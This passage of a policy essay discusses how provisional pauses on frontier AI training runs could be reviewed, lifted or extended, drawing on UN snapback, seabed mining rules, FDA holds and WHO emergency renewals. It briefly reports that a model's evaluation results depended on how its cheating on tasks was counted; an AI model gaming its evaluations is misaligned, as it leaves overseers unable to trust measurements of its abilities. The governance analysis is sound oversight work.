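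The early decision points save money because they let some harmless runs resume before the slowest test is finished. Suppose a test flags 19 harmless runs. If each stays paused for 90 days, developers lose 1,710 days of training in total. If reviewers clear ten on day 7, six on day 30 and the last three on day 90, developers lose 520 days. At the low estimate of $15 million a day, the loss falls from about $25.7 billion to $7.8 billion.

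These numbers assume that the reviewers clear the right runs, but each extra decision point is another chance to release a dangerous run by mistake. Medical trials have a similar problem when researchers check the results before the trial ends. If they check three times at evenly spaced points, and each time accept a result that chance would produce 5% of the time, the overall risk of a false positive rises from 5% to about 11%. One standard rule from 1979 corrects for this by making the early checks much stricter. The result must be one that chance would produce in only about one in 2,000 trials at the first check, about one in 70 at the second, and about one in 22 at the last.

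Reviewers could apply the same principle to lifting a pause, requiring stronger evidence to lift it early. On day 7 they would lift it only with a specific explanation of the false alarm, such as proof that the model had seen the answers. A reassuring second score alone would not be enough until day 30. They could not apply the exact statistical rule, because much of the evidence is expert judgement.

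The FRONTIER Act's 45-day limit on provisional orders would leave time for only the first two of these points, and for biology the best evidence would still be months away. The bill could allow a longer period for named dangers whose tests are slow, and ease the restriction after day 45 to limit the burden.

Some preparation would shorten the slow tests. A government could keep a standing group of volunteers and an approved laboratory plan, so that a trial started within days of the trigger. Hong and colleagues' laboratory work took about two months, so a trial might just produce its first results by day 90 if it were prepared in advance, but not otherwise.

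### Who decides

Whoever ordered the pause is badly placed to judge whether to confirm it, because lifting it can look like admitting a mistake. The developer has the opposite bias, because it loses money every day the pause lasts. In OpenAI's pauses, the company was both the developer and the one that ordered the pause. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Secretary issue both the provisional and the final order.

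A small standing panel could instead decide whether to confirm or lift the pause. Its members would receive the evidence from the first day, so they would not need time to catch up, and the official who ordered the pause would argue for it before them. But the panel would know less about the case than the people working on it directly, and a confident technical team might sway it too easily.

The testers also need independence, but they currently depend on the companies for access. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. METR says that this review did not alter its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on non-public information. It adds that nobody should treat the evaluation as formal oversight. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October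 2026* (2026), METR discloses that it could state its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the evidence could help other developers go faster.

Bot Mutiny also reports that, partway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. It adds that METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. A panel that can confirm a halt would therefore need a legal right to the evidence, including the parts the public can't see.

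### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof can decide the outcome when the evidence stays mixed. METR put GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at either 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated cheating. The developer would point to the lower figure and the regulator to the higher one, so the outcome could depend on whether the regulator had to prove the model dangerous or the developer had to prove it safe.

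If the authority could confirm a pause because it cannot rule out danger, many provisional pauses would turn into lasting halts. But if the authority had the whole burden of proof, unclear test results would favour the developer, which controls much of what the testers need.

A sensible compromise is to divide the burden of proof. The authority should have to show, using tests the panel accepts, that the dangerous ability is probably real. If the developer withheld access or delayed the testers, the panel should assume that the missing evidence was unfavourable to the developer. Once the authority has made its case, the developer should have to show that its safeguards cover the ability, because it designed them and knows their weaknesses. Under this rule, Astra's review would have ended much as it did, except that someone other than OpenAI would have judged the new security requirements.

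The panel should answer narrow questions. Finke considers asking a council of experts for the overall likelihood that AI will cause a catastrophe, but notes that governments would disagree with the council about which risks matter most and how cautious to be. A panel reviewing one training run would have the same trouble if asked whether the model is safe, but it could more easily agree on whether the model can break into a hardened browser without help.

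### Confirming, lifting or restarting in steps

The panel can confirm the halt, lift it, or replace it with conditions. Confirming makes sense if the ability is real and no available safeguard is good enough. Lifting makes sense if the finding was wrong, or the model has the ability but existing safeguards cover it. Many cases will fall between these, and conditions let work continue while the remaining uncertainty is reduced.

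Some conditions are simple, such as no internet access during training or outside monitoring of every task. Another is a cap on computing power that rises in steps. Finke proposes an international agreement with such a cap on the training of any one model. The cap rises each time the parties meet a *relaxation condition*, an agreed sign that the risk has fallen. A high enough cap would in effect end the agreement.

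The same method could restart a single run. Suppose a developer planned to use 100 units of computing power and the pause stopped it at 40. The panel could allow the run to reach 50, require tests, and then allow 60. Steps of 10 units would require six rounds of tests, adding 30 days if each round took five days. Steps of 20 units would halve that, but the model could then gain more ability between tests. OpenAI did something similar in August, when it trained on a smaller scale before restarting its largest run.

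Computing power is easy to count but a poor measure of danger. Finke notes that models would keep improving under a fixed cap because developers would find better data and methods. This is a bigger problem in the RL stage, where a new set of practice tasks can teach a model a dangerous skill with relatively little computing. Each step should therefore also depend on test results, and if a result is bad, the run should return to its last safe checkpoint.

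Finke suggests judging any exit condition by its accuracy (whether it tracks the real risk) and its verifiability (whether everyone can tell that a developer has met it). The two often conflict. A fixed end date is easy to verify but inaccurate, since developers can spend the pause preparing to speed up. Progress in safety research is a more accurate sign, but people will argue about whether it has happened. Companies would also try to meet the wording of the condition regardless of its purpose, so the panel should keep some of its tests secret.

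A confirmed halt also needs exit conditions, and existing treaties are little help in writing them. Finke examined eight international agreements, on subjects from nuclear weapons to the ozone layer, and found none that specified what would have to be achieved for the treaty to end. They mostly set rules for countries leaving early. For AI, he recommends starting the restrictions at once and giving a new organisation five years to propose the conditions for relaxing them. If governments can't agree on the proposal by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could withdraw earlier with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far.

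After weeks of studying the model, the reviewers of a halted training run should be able to write down which finding would have to change for the halt to end, and which test would show that it had. A treaty can reasonably leave its exit conditions until later, because nobody yet knows what would make much stronger AI safe, but a halt on a single run should not.

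## When the review deadline passes without a decision

Reviewers can reach the deadline without an answer. The slowest test may still be running, the developer may have denied them access to the model, or the decision-makers may disagree. The default outcome then determines whether training resumes, so everyone involved has reason to plan around it from the first day of the pause.

### Three possible defaults

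Under a *lapse rule*, the pause ends at the deadline unless the authority has confirmed the halt. The FRONTIER Act would work this way, because it would limit provisional orders to 45 days.

Under a *continuation rule*, the pause stays in place until someone decides to lift it, as with clinical holds on drug trials. OpenAI's 30-minute rule comes close to this, since an alert that nobody clears should lead to a stop.

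Under a *referral rule*, the decision passes to a higher body with a new deadline. In England, an applicant for planning permission who gets no answer within the statutory period can treat the silence as a refusal, known as a "deemed refusal", and appeal to the national planning inspectors. The applicant can't build in the meantime. A training pause would also need a rule on whether it continues during the appeal, and another in case the higher body misses its own deadline. Referral therefore only postpones the choice between letting the pause lapse and continuing it.

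### Who gains from delay

Suppose a pause costs a developer $15 million a day, the low estimate for a full stop, and the review deadline is day 30. The reviewers need 20 days with full access and learn nothing without access. If they get full access, there is a one-in-three chance that they will confirm the halt, and confirmation would cost the developer another $1 billion.

If the developer cooperates, it expects to lose $300 million during the review and, on average, $333 million from the possible halt, or $633 million in all. If it refuses access under a lapse rule, it loses $450 million over the 30 days and then resumes training, so refusing saves it $183 million. Under a continuation rule, refusing costs it $15 million a day with no end date, and by day 43 it has lost more than the expected loss from cooperating.

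A developer that is fairly sure its model is harmless will let the reviewers in even under a lapse rule. If it puts the chance of a confirmed halt at 5%, cooperating has an expected cost of $350 million. With these numbers, refusing is cheaper only when the developer puts that chance above 15%, so the developers that stall under a lapse rule are mostly those with something to fear from the review. The calculation leaves out reputation, which would lead some of these developers to cooperate anyway.

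Under a continuation rule, which keeps the halt in place until a decision is made, other parties gain from delay. A government whose own laboratories are catching up benefits from every extra day that the leader is paused, and it loses almost nothing by asking for another round of tests or withholding its vote. Governments that want AI development to slow down also have a reason to block a decision.

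| Default | Who gains from delay | How they could cause it | Who has to push for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse | The developer and its government | Refuse access or argue over its terms | The authority that ordered the pause |
| Continuation | Rival developers, their governments, and governments that want AI to slow down | Block votes or ask for more tests | The developer |
| Referral | Whoever expects the higher body to take their side | Let the first deadline pass | Whoever expects to lose there |

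The default also affects how hard the authority works. An understaffed regulator that misses the deadline loses the pause under a lapse rule but keeps it under a continuation rule.

### How the same votes give opposite results

A council of 15 governments might need a two-thirds majority, or ten votes, to decide anything. If eight members want to confirm a halt and seven want to lift the pause, neither side has enough votes. Training then resumes under a lapse rule, although most of the council wanted it stopped. Under a continuation rule, the same eight votes are enough to keep the run stopped indefinitely.

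| Members who want the halt | Result under a lapse rule | Result under a continuation rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | Halt confirmed | Halt confirmed |
| 6 to 9 | Training resumes | Pause continues |
| 5 or fewer | Training resumes | Training resumes |

The default matters only in the middle row, where disputed cases are likely to fall. Any six members can end a pause under a lapse rule or prolong it under a continuation rule. A higher voting requirement would leave more cases to the default. If the council needed 12 votes, the default would decide every split from 4 to 11. In a council that works by consensus, such as the one in MIRI's draft treaty, the default would decide almost every disagreement.

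### How UN sanctions on Iran came back

The UN Security Council has 15 members. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. If Iran later broke the deal, Russia or China could have vetoed any attempt to restore the sanctions. The drafters of Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, avoided this by making the Council vote on whether to *keep* the relief. The United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) reprints the procedure, known as snapback:

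1. Any state that is party to the deal can notify the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance".
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution continuing the relief. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. If the Council does not adopt that resolution, the sanctions in six earlier resolutions return at midnight Greenwich time after the thirtieth day.
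4. The state that gave notice can stop the process by reporting that the parties have resolved the issue.

A veto could now block only the relief. Under the same resolution, inaction could also have the opposite effect. When a committee of the parties recommended allowing certain nuclear-related trade with Iran, the recommendation took effect unless the Council rejected it within five working days.

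The first attempt to use snapback failed in a dispute over who could trigger it. The United States had left the deal in 2018 but tried to restore the sanctions in August 2020. In a letter that the United Nations (2020) circulated, it argued that the resolution named it as a participant and so gave it a fixed right to restore them. Most Council members disagreed, and the Council's president took no action.

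France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. They offered to extend the sanctions relief if Iran resumed cooperation with international inspectors, addressed concerns about its stock of enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. Iran signed an agreement with the inspectors' agency on 9 September, but the three governments did not think it went far enough. On 19 September the resolution to keep the relief failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month extension, which failed by the same count. The sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time.

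In an ordinary vote on new sanctions, those nine members could have supplied the nine votes needed to adopt a resolution, but Russia and China would almost certainly have vetoed it.

Russia and Iran rejected the outcome. Russia's representative said "there has been no snapback", and Iran's foreign minister called any revival of the sanctions "null and void", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025). Russia argued that the three European governments had themselves broken the deal, and China blamed Iran's breaches on the American withdrawal. Britain replied that the procedure required only notice from a party that believed there had been significant non-performance.

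Britain's reading seems better, since the resolution refers to what the notifying state "believes" and requires no proof. The inspectors' reports supported the complaint in this case, but the procedure would have run the same way without them.

The two sides also disagree about what happened on 18 October 2025, when Resolution 2231 was due to expire. According to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026), Russia maintains that the expiry removed the Iranian nuclear issue from the Council's agenda. But under its own terms, the resolution does not expire if the sanctions have already returned, so Russia's argument works only if the snapback was invalid.

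A panel of experts was supposed to monitor the restored sanctions, but the Council never appointed it because appointments need consensus. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, with 11 members in favour and two abstaining (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). The default had restored the sanctions on paper, but any later step that needed a new decision could be blocked. An AI pause that continued by default would have the same weakness unless the inspectors' appointments and budget also continued by default.

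MIRI's draft treaty would give the United States and China a veto, which either could use to protect its own laboratory. Governments could prevent this with the snapback method, under which a pause would stand unless both countries agreed to end it. But either country could then keep the other's training run stopped for as long as it liked. Neither government seems likely to accept that without a firm end date. Iran accepted snapback for only ten years, and in exchange for relief from sanctions.

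### The missed deadline for seabed mining

The International Seabed Authority, created under the UN law of the sea treaty, regulates mining of the ocean floor outside national waters. It has yet to finish its rules for commercial mining. The *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* lets a state whose company intends to apply for a mining permit ask the Authority's Council to finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it "shall none the less consider and provisionally approve" the applicant's mining plan.

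Nauru, a Pacific island state sponsoring a subsidiary of The Metals Company, invoked the clause in June 2021, with effect from 9 July. The two-year deadline passed on 9 July 2023 with no rules adopted. Twelve days later, the International Seabed Authority (2023) noted that nobody had applied, repeated that commercial mining should not take place without rules, and set a new target of 2025. In a second decision the same day, it put off deciding what the clause would require if someone did apply. The wording is open to dispute because "consider" suggests that the Council may refuse an application, while "provisionally approve" suggests that it must approve one.

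Another clause in the 1994 agreement makes inaction even more favourable to miners. If the Authority's technical commission recommends a plan, the 36-member Council normally has 60 days to reject it, after which the plan counts as approved. Rejection requires both a two-thirds majority and a majority in each of the Council's voting groups. Three of those groups have only four members, so two states in one of them can block the rejection of a plan that the other 34 all oppose. If the commission makes no recommendation, the Council needs a two-thirds majority to approve the plan.

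Nobody has tested these rules. Nauru's contractor said in August 2023 that it would rather wait for the mining regulations but reserved its right to apply without them, according to RNZ (2023). In March 2025 The Metals Company's American subsidiary announced that it would apply under the law of the United States, which is not a party to the treaty. A month later, President Trump signed an order to speed up American permits for mining the international seabed.

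By July 2026 the Authority's rules were still unfinished and 46 countries supported a moratorium or precautionary pause, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2nd Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026). Negotiations will probably continue into 2027, according to the Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026). The American delegation said in July that its government had not approved any applications. *The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi, October 2026) says the United States had begun to license commercial seabed mining, which may mean that it had issued a permit since July or only that the licensing process was under way.

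The default was meant to make the Council finish its work, but the Council did not finish. States that disliked the default questioned its meaning, and the company that stood to benefit found another government to apply to. American demand for minerals might have opened that route anyway, so the missed deadline explains the company's move only in part, at most. A developer facing a long pause could similarly move its work to a country outside the agreement, if it could find enough chips there.

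### Silence in drug trials and under the EU AI Act

A new drug trial can go ahead if the FDA doesn't put it on hold within 30 days. The agency puts only a small share of new applications on hold in that time, so the rest can proceed without individual approvals. The FDA can still impose a hold later.

Once a clinical hold is in place, the company cannot restart without the FDA's permission, so the hold continues if the agency does not respond. The agency thus changes the default when it has found a reason for concern. An AI training pause also follows a finding, so the comparison favours continuing the pause. But clinical holds often last for months, and a provisional pause is easier to justify on weak evidence if it will be over in weeks.

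The EU AI Act keeps a provisional restriction in place while referring it to other authorities, although the Act covers AI systems on the market, not training. If a national authority finds that a system poses a risk and the company does not fix it in time, the authority can provisionally ban or withdraw the system in its own country. It must notify the European Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the restriction counts as justified, and the other countries must restrict the system too. The period is 30 days for practices the Act prohibits, such as certain kinds of social scoring.

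A single objection sends the measure to the Commission, which has six months from the original notice to rule on it, or 60 days for a prohibited practice. The Act sets no default outcome if the Commission misses this deadline. The main weakness of treating silence as approval is that silence may reflect inattention. A small national authority may have nobody free to study another country's ban, but the ban applies across the Union if no one objects within three months.

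### Ways to improve the default

One option is for the pause to lapse at the deadline if the developer has given the agreed access, and to continue if it hasn't. In the example above, refusing access would no longer save the developer $183 million, so it would have good reason to let the reviewers in. Slow testing or a deadlocked council also could not keep a cooperative developer's run stopped past the deadline.

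The objection is that somebody must judge whether the developer cooperated. A council split over the danger will probably also split over whether the developer gave enough access, and an authority that has run out of time has an incentive to complain about missing documents. A list of required access, agreed before any alarm, would settle most of these disputes. But if a cooperative developer's model were dangerous and hard to test, its training run would still restart.

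A simpler rule is to stop the clock whenever reviewers lack the agreed access. If a developer refuses access on day 5 and restores it on day 17, a deadline of day 30 moves to day 42. The European Commission can stop the clock in merger reviews when companies fail to supply information it has formally demanded. The rule adds no penalty beyond the time the developer wasted, and applying it requires establishing only the dates, not whether the developer acted in good faith.

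An authority could abuse the power to stop the clock by demanding something unreasonable and treating the refusal as a reason to use it. The independent panel that decides on the halt could rule on such disputes within a couple of days. If a developer never gives in, the clock could also stay stopped indefinitely, and the provisional pause could become a lasting halt without any finding of danger. Capping the stoppage would prevent that, but the developer would then know how long it had to hold out. The cap seems worse, since the developer can restart the clock whenever it chooses by complying.

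A council could also allow itself one extension, but require more votes for it than for a decision. If ten of 15 votes were enough either to confirm a halt or to extend the pause, nervous members would tend to extend. If an extension took 12 votes, they would have more reason to decide. But four members could then block an extension even when everyone can see that an important test is two weeks from finishing. A single extension may also be too short for a review in biology.

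The extension should at least specify the missing evidence. When Russia and China proposed six more months of sanctions relief for Iran, Slovenia objected that the extra time should come with precisely defined conditions. For a training run, the conditions could list the unfinished tests and the date each will end.

Finally, the rules could require the authority to publish a reason whenever a pause lapses without a decision. The public would learn whether the reviewers had run out of time, lacked access or failed to agree, and a government that had blocked the decision would have to defend itself. Publishing a reason would not stop a dangerous run from restarting. A detailed explanation could also help attackers by revealing what the model can do, while a cautious one could become boilerplate. The authority could publish the vote and the list of unfinished tests, and give the results only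 to the panel and to legislators with clearance.

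## Renewable emergency measures: the World Health Organization's three-month rule

Any rule that lets an authority extend a provisional pause needs some way to keep the extensions from becoming automatic. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, has long dealt with this problem. It administers the International Health Regulations, a treaty among 196 countries about diseases that cross borders. Under the treaty, WHO's emergency advice to governments expires after three months unless the head of the agency renews it. WHO has declared nine emergencies under the treaty since 2009, and two are still in force.

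### How an emergency begins

The current procedure is in the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024).

1. A government that detects a possible international emergency must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing it. WHO can also follow up reports from other sources, and the government then has 24 hours to give a first reply.
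2. WHO's Director-General forms a preliminary view and consults the affected government. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the Director-General must take the question to an Emergency Committee.
3. The Director-General picks the committee's members from a standing list of experts. The affected government can present its case but can't postpone the meeting.
4. The Director-General decides, under Article 12, whether there is a "public health emergency of international concern". This means an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The committee only advises.
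5. If there is an emergency, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers as they leave an affected country. WHO must publish them with the supporting evidence and the committee's views.
6. Under Article 15, the recommendations expire automatically after three months. The Director-General can renew them for up to three months at a time, or end them early.

Temporary recommendations also may not continue beyond the second World Health Assembly held after the emergency was declared. The Assembly is the annual meeting of member states each May, so the limit is about 13 months for an emergency declared in April and 23 months for one declared in June.

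The three-month limit applies only to the recommendations. The finding that an emergency exists stands until the Director-General ends it, although in practice the committee reviews both together.

For risks that last longer, WHO can issue standing recommendations, which are also non-binding. A separate Review Committee advises on these. The Regulations set no time limit for them, but the Director-General put end dates on the ones for COVID-19 and mpox, according to *Standing Recommendations under the International Health Regulations (2005)*, a briefing from the American Society of International Law. WHO can thus end an emergency without withdrawing all its advice, which makes ending one less risky.

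### The 2024 amendments

The COVID-19 pandemic exposed weaknesses in these rules, and in January 2022 WHO's Executive Board urged members to consider changing them (Berman, 2024). The Assembly adopted amendments on 1 June 2024. They took effect on 19 September 2025, or a year later for four countries that had rejected an earlier set of changes, according to WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). The United States rejected the 2024 amendments in July 2025.

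The amendments added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". The disease must be spreading widely in several countries, exceeding what their health systems can handle and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing all of these. It must also require rapid international action involving whole governments and societies. The Director-General has not yet declared a pandemic emergency. A declaration leads to the same kind of non-binding recommendations as the lower level, so its main effect is to signal greater alarm.

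In 2015, an independent panel on the West African Ebola epidemic suggested a new alert level below a full emergency, so that WHO could raise the alarm earlier. This level would have been closer to a provisional pause, because it would have allowed a milder response on weaker evidence.

### The nine emergencies

| Emergency | Declared | Ended | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 25 April 2009 | 10 August 2010 | 15 months |
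| Polio | 5 May 2014 | Still in force | More than 12 years |
| Ebola, West Africa | 8 August 2014 | 29 March 2016 | Nearly 20 months |
| Zika | 1 February 2016 | 18 November 2016 | More than 9 months |
| Ebola, Democratic Republic of the Congo | 17 July 2019 | 26 June 2020 | 11 months |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | 5 May 2023 | 39 months |
| Mpox | 23 July 2022 | 11 May 2023 | More than 9 months |
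| Mpox | 14 August 2024 | 5 September 2025 | Nearly 13 months |
| Ebola, Democratic Republic of the Congo | 17 May 2026 | Still in force | More than 6 months so far |

No WHO emergency has ended at its first three-month mark, and the shortest lasted more than nine months. WHO declares emergencies only for serious outbreaks, so some renewals were to be expected. Still, a measure's initial term is a poor guide to how long it will last.

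Critics accused WHO of overreacting to H1N1, because governments had ordered large amounts of vaccine for a disease that turned out to be mild for most people. WHO had also kept nearly all the committee members' names secret until the emergency ended, which fed suspicion that drug companies had influenced them. In 2011, an independent review chaired by Harvey Fineberg found no evidence of commercial influence, but it criticised the secrecy and the lack of a consistent way to describe a pandemic's severity. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths by the end of the emergency, but researchers later estimated that around 284,000 people died in the first year. That is roughly the low end of the estimates for an ordinary flu year, but the victims were much younger than usual. Given the higher toll and the victims' ages, the charge of overreaction looks weaker now than it did in 2010.

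Guinea reported Ebola in March 2014, but WHO did not declare an emergency until August, when more than 900 people had died. The West African epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000. The 2015 panel found the delay unjustifiable. The Associated Press reported that officials had worried in June 2014 that a declaration might anger the affected countries, damage their economies or disrupt the pilgrimage to Mecca. Memories of H1N1 may also have made them cautious. In the next Ebola emergency, the committee advised against a declaration three times before supporting one in July 2019.

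The delay over COVID-19 was shorter. The committee was divided on 22 and 23 January 2020, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency a week later. An independent panel concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency at the committee's first meeting. It also concluded that many governments then wasted February waiting to see what would happen.

The Zika emergency comes closest to a two-stage measure. WHO acted on clusters of babies born with abnormally small heads in Brazil, when the link to the virus was only suspected. Within about two months, scientists broadly agreed that Zika was a cause. WHO kept the emergency in place until November, then moved the work into a long-term programme because the confirmed danger still called for action, but of a different kind.

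### Ebola in 2026

On 17 May 2026, Tedros declared an emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda before any committee had met. WHO (2026) says that no Director-General had done this before. The evidence was limited. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) listed eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in Congo's Ituri province, and WHO acknowledged "significant uncertainties" about the true number of infections. But eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, and two patients with no apparent link to each other had been found in Uganda's capital, which suggested a much larger outbreak. The strain also had no approved vaccine or treatment.

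The committee met two days later and agreed. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases in Congo and 5,678 deaths by 17 November. The early alarm was right, though it did not stop the epidemic.

The renewals came slightly late. Tedros issued the first temporary recommendations on 22 May, so they were due to expire on 22 August. He issued the second set on 24 August, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee on the epidemic of Ebola* (2026), and the third on 25 November, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026). On a strict count, the advice lapsed for two days in August and one in November. Such gaps hardly matter for recommendations that governments are free to ignore, but if a binding pause on a training run lapsed for a day, the developer could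 lawfully restart the run.

### Polio and the outer limit

The polio emergency shows that expiry dates do not always keep measures temporary. WHO declared the emergency in 2014 and asked the committee to reassess it every three months, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status*. The committee has met 46 times, according to *Polio*, a page on the British travel-health site TravelHealthPro. The first meeting led to the declaration and the other 45 to renewals.

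The meetings have also slipped behind schedule, averaging about 3.3 months apart. According to TravelHealthPro, WHO published the results of the 43rd meeting on 11 November 2025 and those of the 44th on 4 March 2026. Unless the extensions took effect on other dates, the recommendations lapsed for three weeks in between.

The polio renewals are hard to reconcile with the outer limit, which fell at the second Assembly after the declaration, in May 2015. The Regulations make no exception for polio. The most plausible defence is that the Director-General finds at each review that the emergency continues, and that each finding counts as a new determination with a new limit. If so, the outer limit never binds a Director-General who keeps renewing. The same problem arises with COVID-19, whose limit would have fallen in May 2021. WHO was still issuing temporary recommendations in May 2023, according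 to its *Statement on the fifteenth meeting of the International Health Regulations 2005 Emergency* (2023). Governments could have settled the matter in the 2024 amendments, but they kept the limit's wording almost unchanged.

One argument for keeping the polio emergency in place is that any international spread threatens decades of work to eradicate the disease. But by this reasoning, the emergency has no natural end until eradication succeeds.

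The reviews have had some effect. The committee sets criteria for when a country is no longer infected, and a country that meets them moves to 12 months of monitoring, so its burden can shrink while the emergency continues for others. Each renewal also produces a public statement of the evidence. The three-month rule has forced WHO to make regular, reasoned decisions, but it has not by itself ended any emergency.

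### How often governments followed the advice

Governments have often done more than WHO recommended, usually by restricting travel. *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations* (Worsnop, 2017) found that about a quarter of countries imposed trade or travel barriers during the H1N1 pandemic. *Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak* (Rhymer and Speare, 2017) found that 58 of 187 countries exceeded or disregarded the advice, and that 43 of those barred foreigners who had recently been in the worst-affected countries.

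With COVID-19 the disregard became universal. WHO advised against travel restrictions on 30 January 2020, and by late April the UN's tourism agency found them in every destination it tracked. Countries' failure to follow the Regulations during the pandemic was one reason for amending them, according to Ravelo (2024), in *Will new global health rules help make the world safer?*

Countries went against WHO's advice again during the 2026 Ebola outbreak. On 17 May WHO said that no country should close its borders or restrict travel and trade. The next day the United States announced restrictions on visitors from Congo, Uganda and South Sudan, according to Scientific American's *U.S. bans travel from three African countries as Ebola outbreak spreads* (2026). WHO had recorded no case in South Sudan. Canada, Taiwan, Jordan and others followed, according to The Observer, a Ugandan newspaper. Uganda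 closed its border with Congo, as AJMC's *Uganda Closes Its High Traffic Border* (2026) reports.

The Regulations allow a country to go further than WHO advises if it has scientific grounds and the measure is no more restrictive than necessary. A country whose measure significantly interferes with international traffic must tell WHO within 48 hours and review the measure within three months. WHO can then ask the country to reconsider, as Tedros did publicly in late May, but can't force it to.

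Ignoring WHO's advice is not always a mistake. Australia and New Zealand closed their borders early in the COVID-19 pandemic and had few deaths before vaccines arrived. But travel bans also punish countries for reporting. South Africa announced the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days dozens of governments had barred travellers from southern Africa. Tedros warned in May that travel bans could discourage openness, according to Anadolu Agency's *World Health Organisation chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola* (2026). An AI developer that expects a pause whenever it reports a worrying test result has a similar reason to keep quiet.

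### What carries over to AI pauses

The sequence of May 2026 is worth copying. One official acted on preliminary evidence, experts checked the decision within two days, and the resulting measures had an end date. An AI authority could likewise start a pause on preliminary evidence and have a panel confirm within days that the evidence justified it, long before the full review was over. It could also publish its reasons for each renewal, as the WHO does.

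Having one official decide avoids deadlock, which in a divided council would leave the default in place. In July 2022 the mpox committee leaned against declaring an emergency, by nine members to six, and WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one anyway. A council that needed a two-thirds majority could not have done so. But a single official is easier to pressure, as the worries over Ebola in 2014 suggest. Governments tolerate this power at WHO largely because the recommendations don't bind them. The United States and China are unlikely to give one international official binding power over their laboratories, so the model is more realistic inside a single country. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary such a role, but without a standing committee to advise on each order.

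WHO's recommendations are not binding, so its record is also a poor guide to how hard a developer would fight a renewal. Few people lose much money when WHO extends its advice for another three months. Completely halting a large training run for the same period would cost its developer more than a billion dollars, so the developer would contest every extension. Those challenges would help prevent needless renewals, but they could also wear down a small regulator that was right to extend the halt.

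Evidence about an AI model also arrives more slowly than evidence about an outbreak. An outbreak keeps producing data whether or not anyone intervenes, and in May WHO asked affected countries to report Ebola cases daily, so the committee had about three months of fresh data by its next meeting. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic took 11 weeks, so a panel deciding whether to renew a pause after three months might have only one new study to consider. Because a paused model produces no data unless reviewers run it, the panel could easily end up voting again on the same evidence.

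A renewal rule for AI should therefore require new evidence since the last decision, or at least a dated list of unfinished tests. The limit on the total length of a pause should run from the first day of the first pause. A new finding about the same run should restart that limit only if it concerns a different danger or rests on evidence that did not exist before. Otherwise, an official could keep a run paused indefinitely by repeating the original finding every three months.

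## Temporary bans that lasted longer than planned

WHO's emergency advice expires every three months, but the emergencies tend to last for years. Temporary bans on research and technology have a similar record. Of the eight well-documented bans in the table, six lasted at least three times as long as planned.

| Ban | Planned length | Actual length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, July 1974 | Until a conference in early 1975 | About seven months | Scientists replaced it with safety rules |
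| Commercial whaling, 1986 | Review by 1990 | 40 years so far | Still in force |
| US nuclear tests, October 1992 | Nine months | 33 years by the end of 2025 | The US had carried out no explosive test by then |
| Growing genetically modified crops in Switzerland, November 2005 | Five years | 21 years so far | Still in force, now until the end of 2030 |
| US deep-water drilling, May 2010 | Six months | Four and a half months | The government lifted it early |
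| H5N1 flu transmission research, January 2012 | 60 days | One year and three days | The researchers declared it over |
| US funding for some gain-of-function research, October 2014 | Less than a year | Three years and two months | A new review process replaced it |
| US funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, May 2025 | 120 days | At least 16 months | Still in force in September 2026 |

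### The 60-day flu moratorium

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. After a public outcry, flu researchers announced on 20 January 2012 that for 60 days they would not try to make the virus spread more easily in mammals, or experiment with live viruses that already spread between ferrets, according to *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

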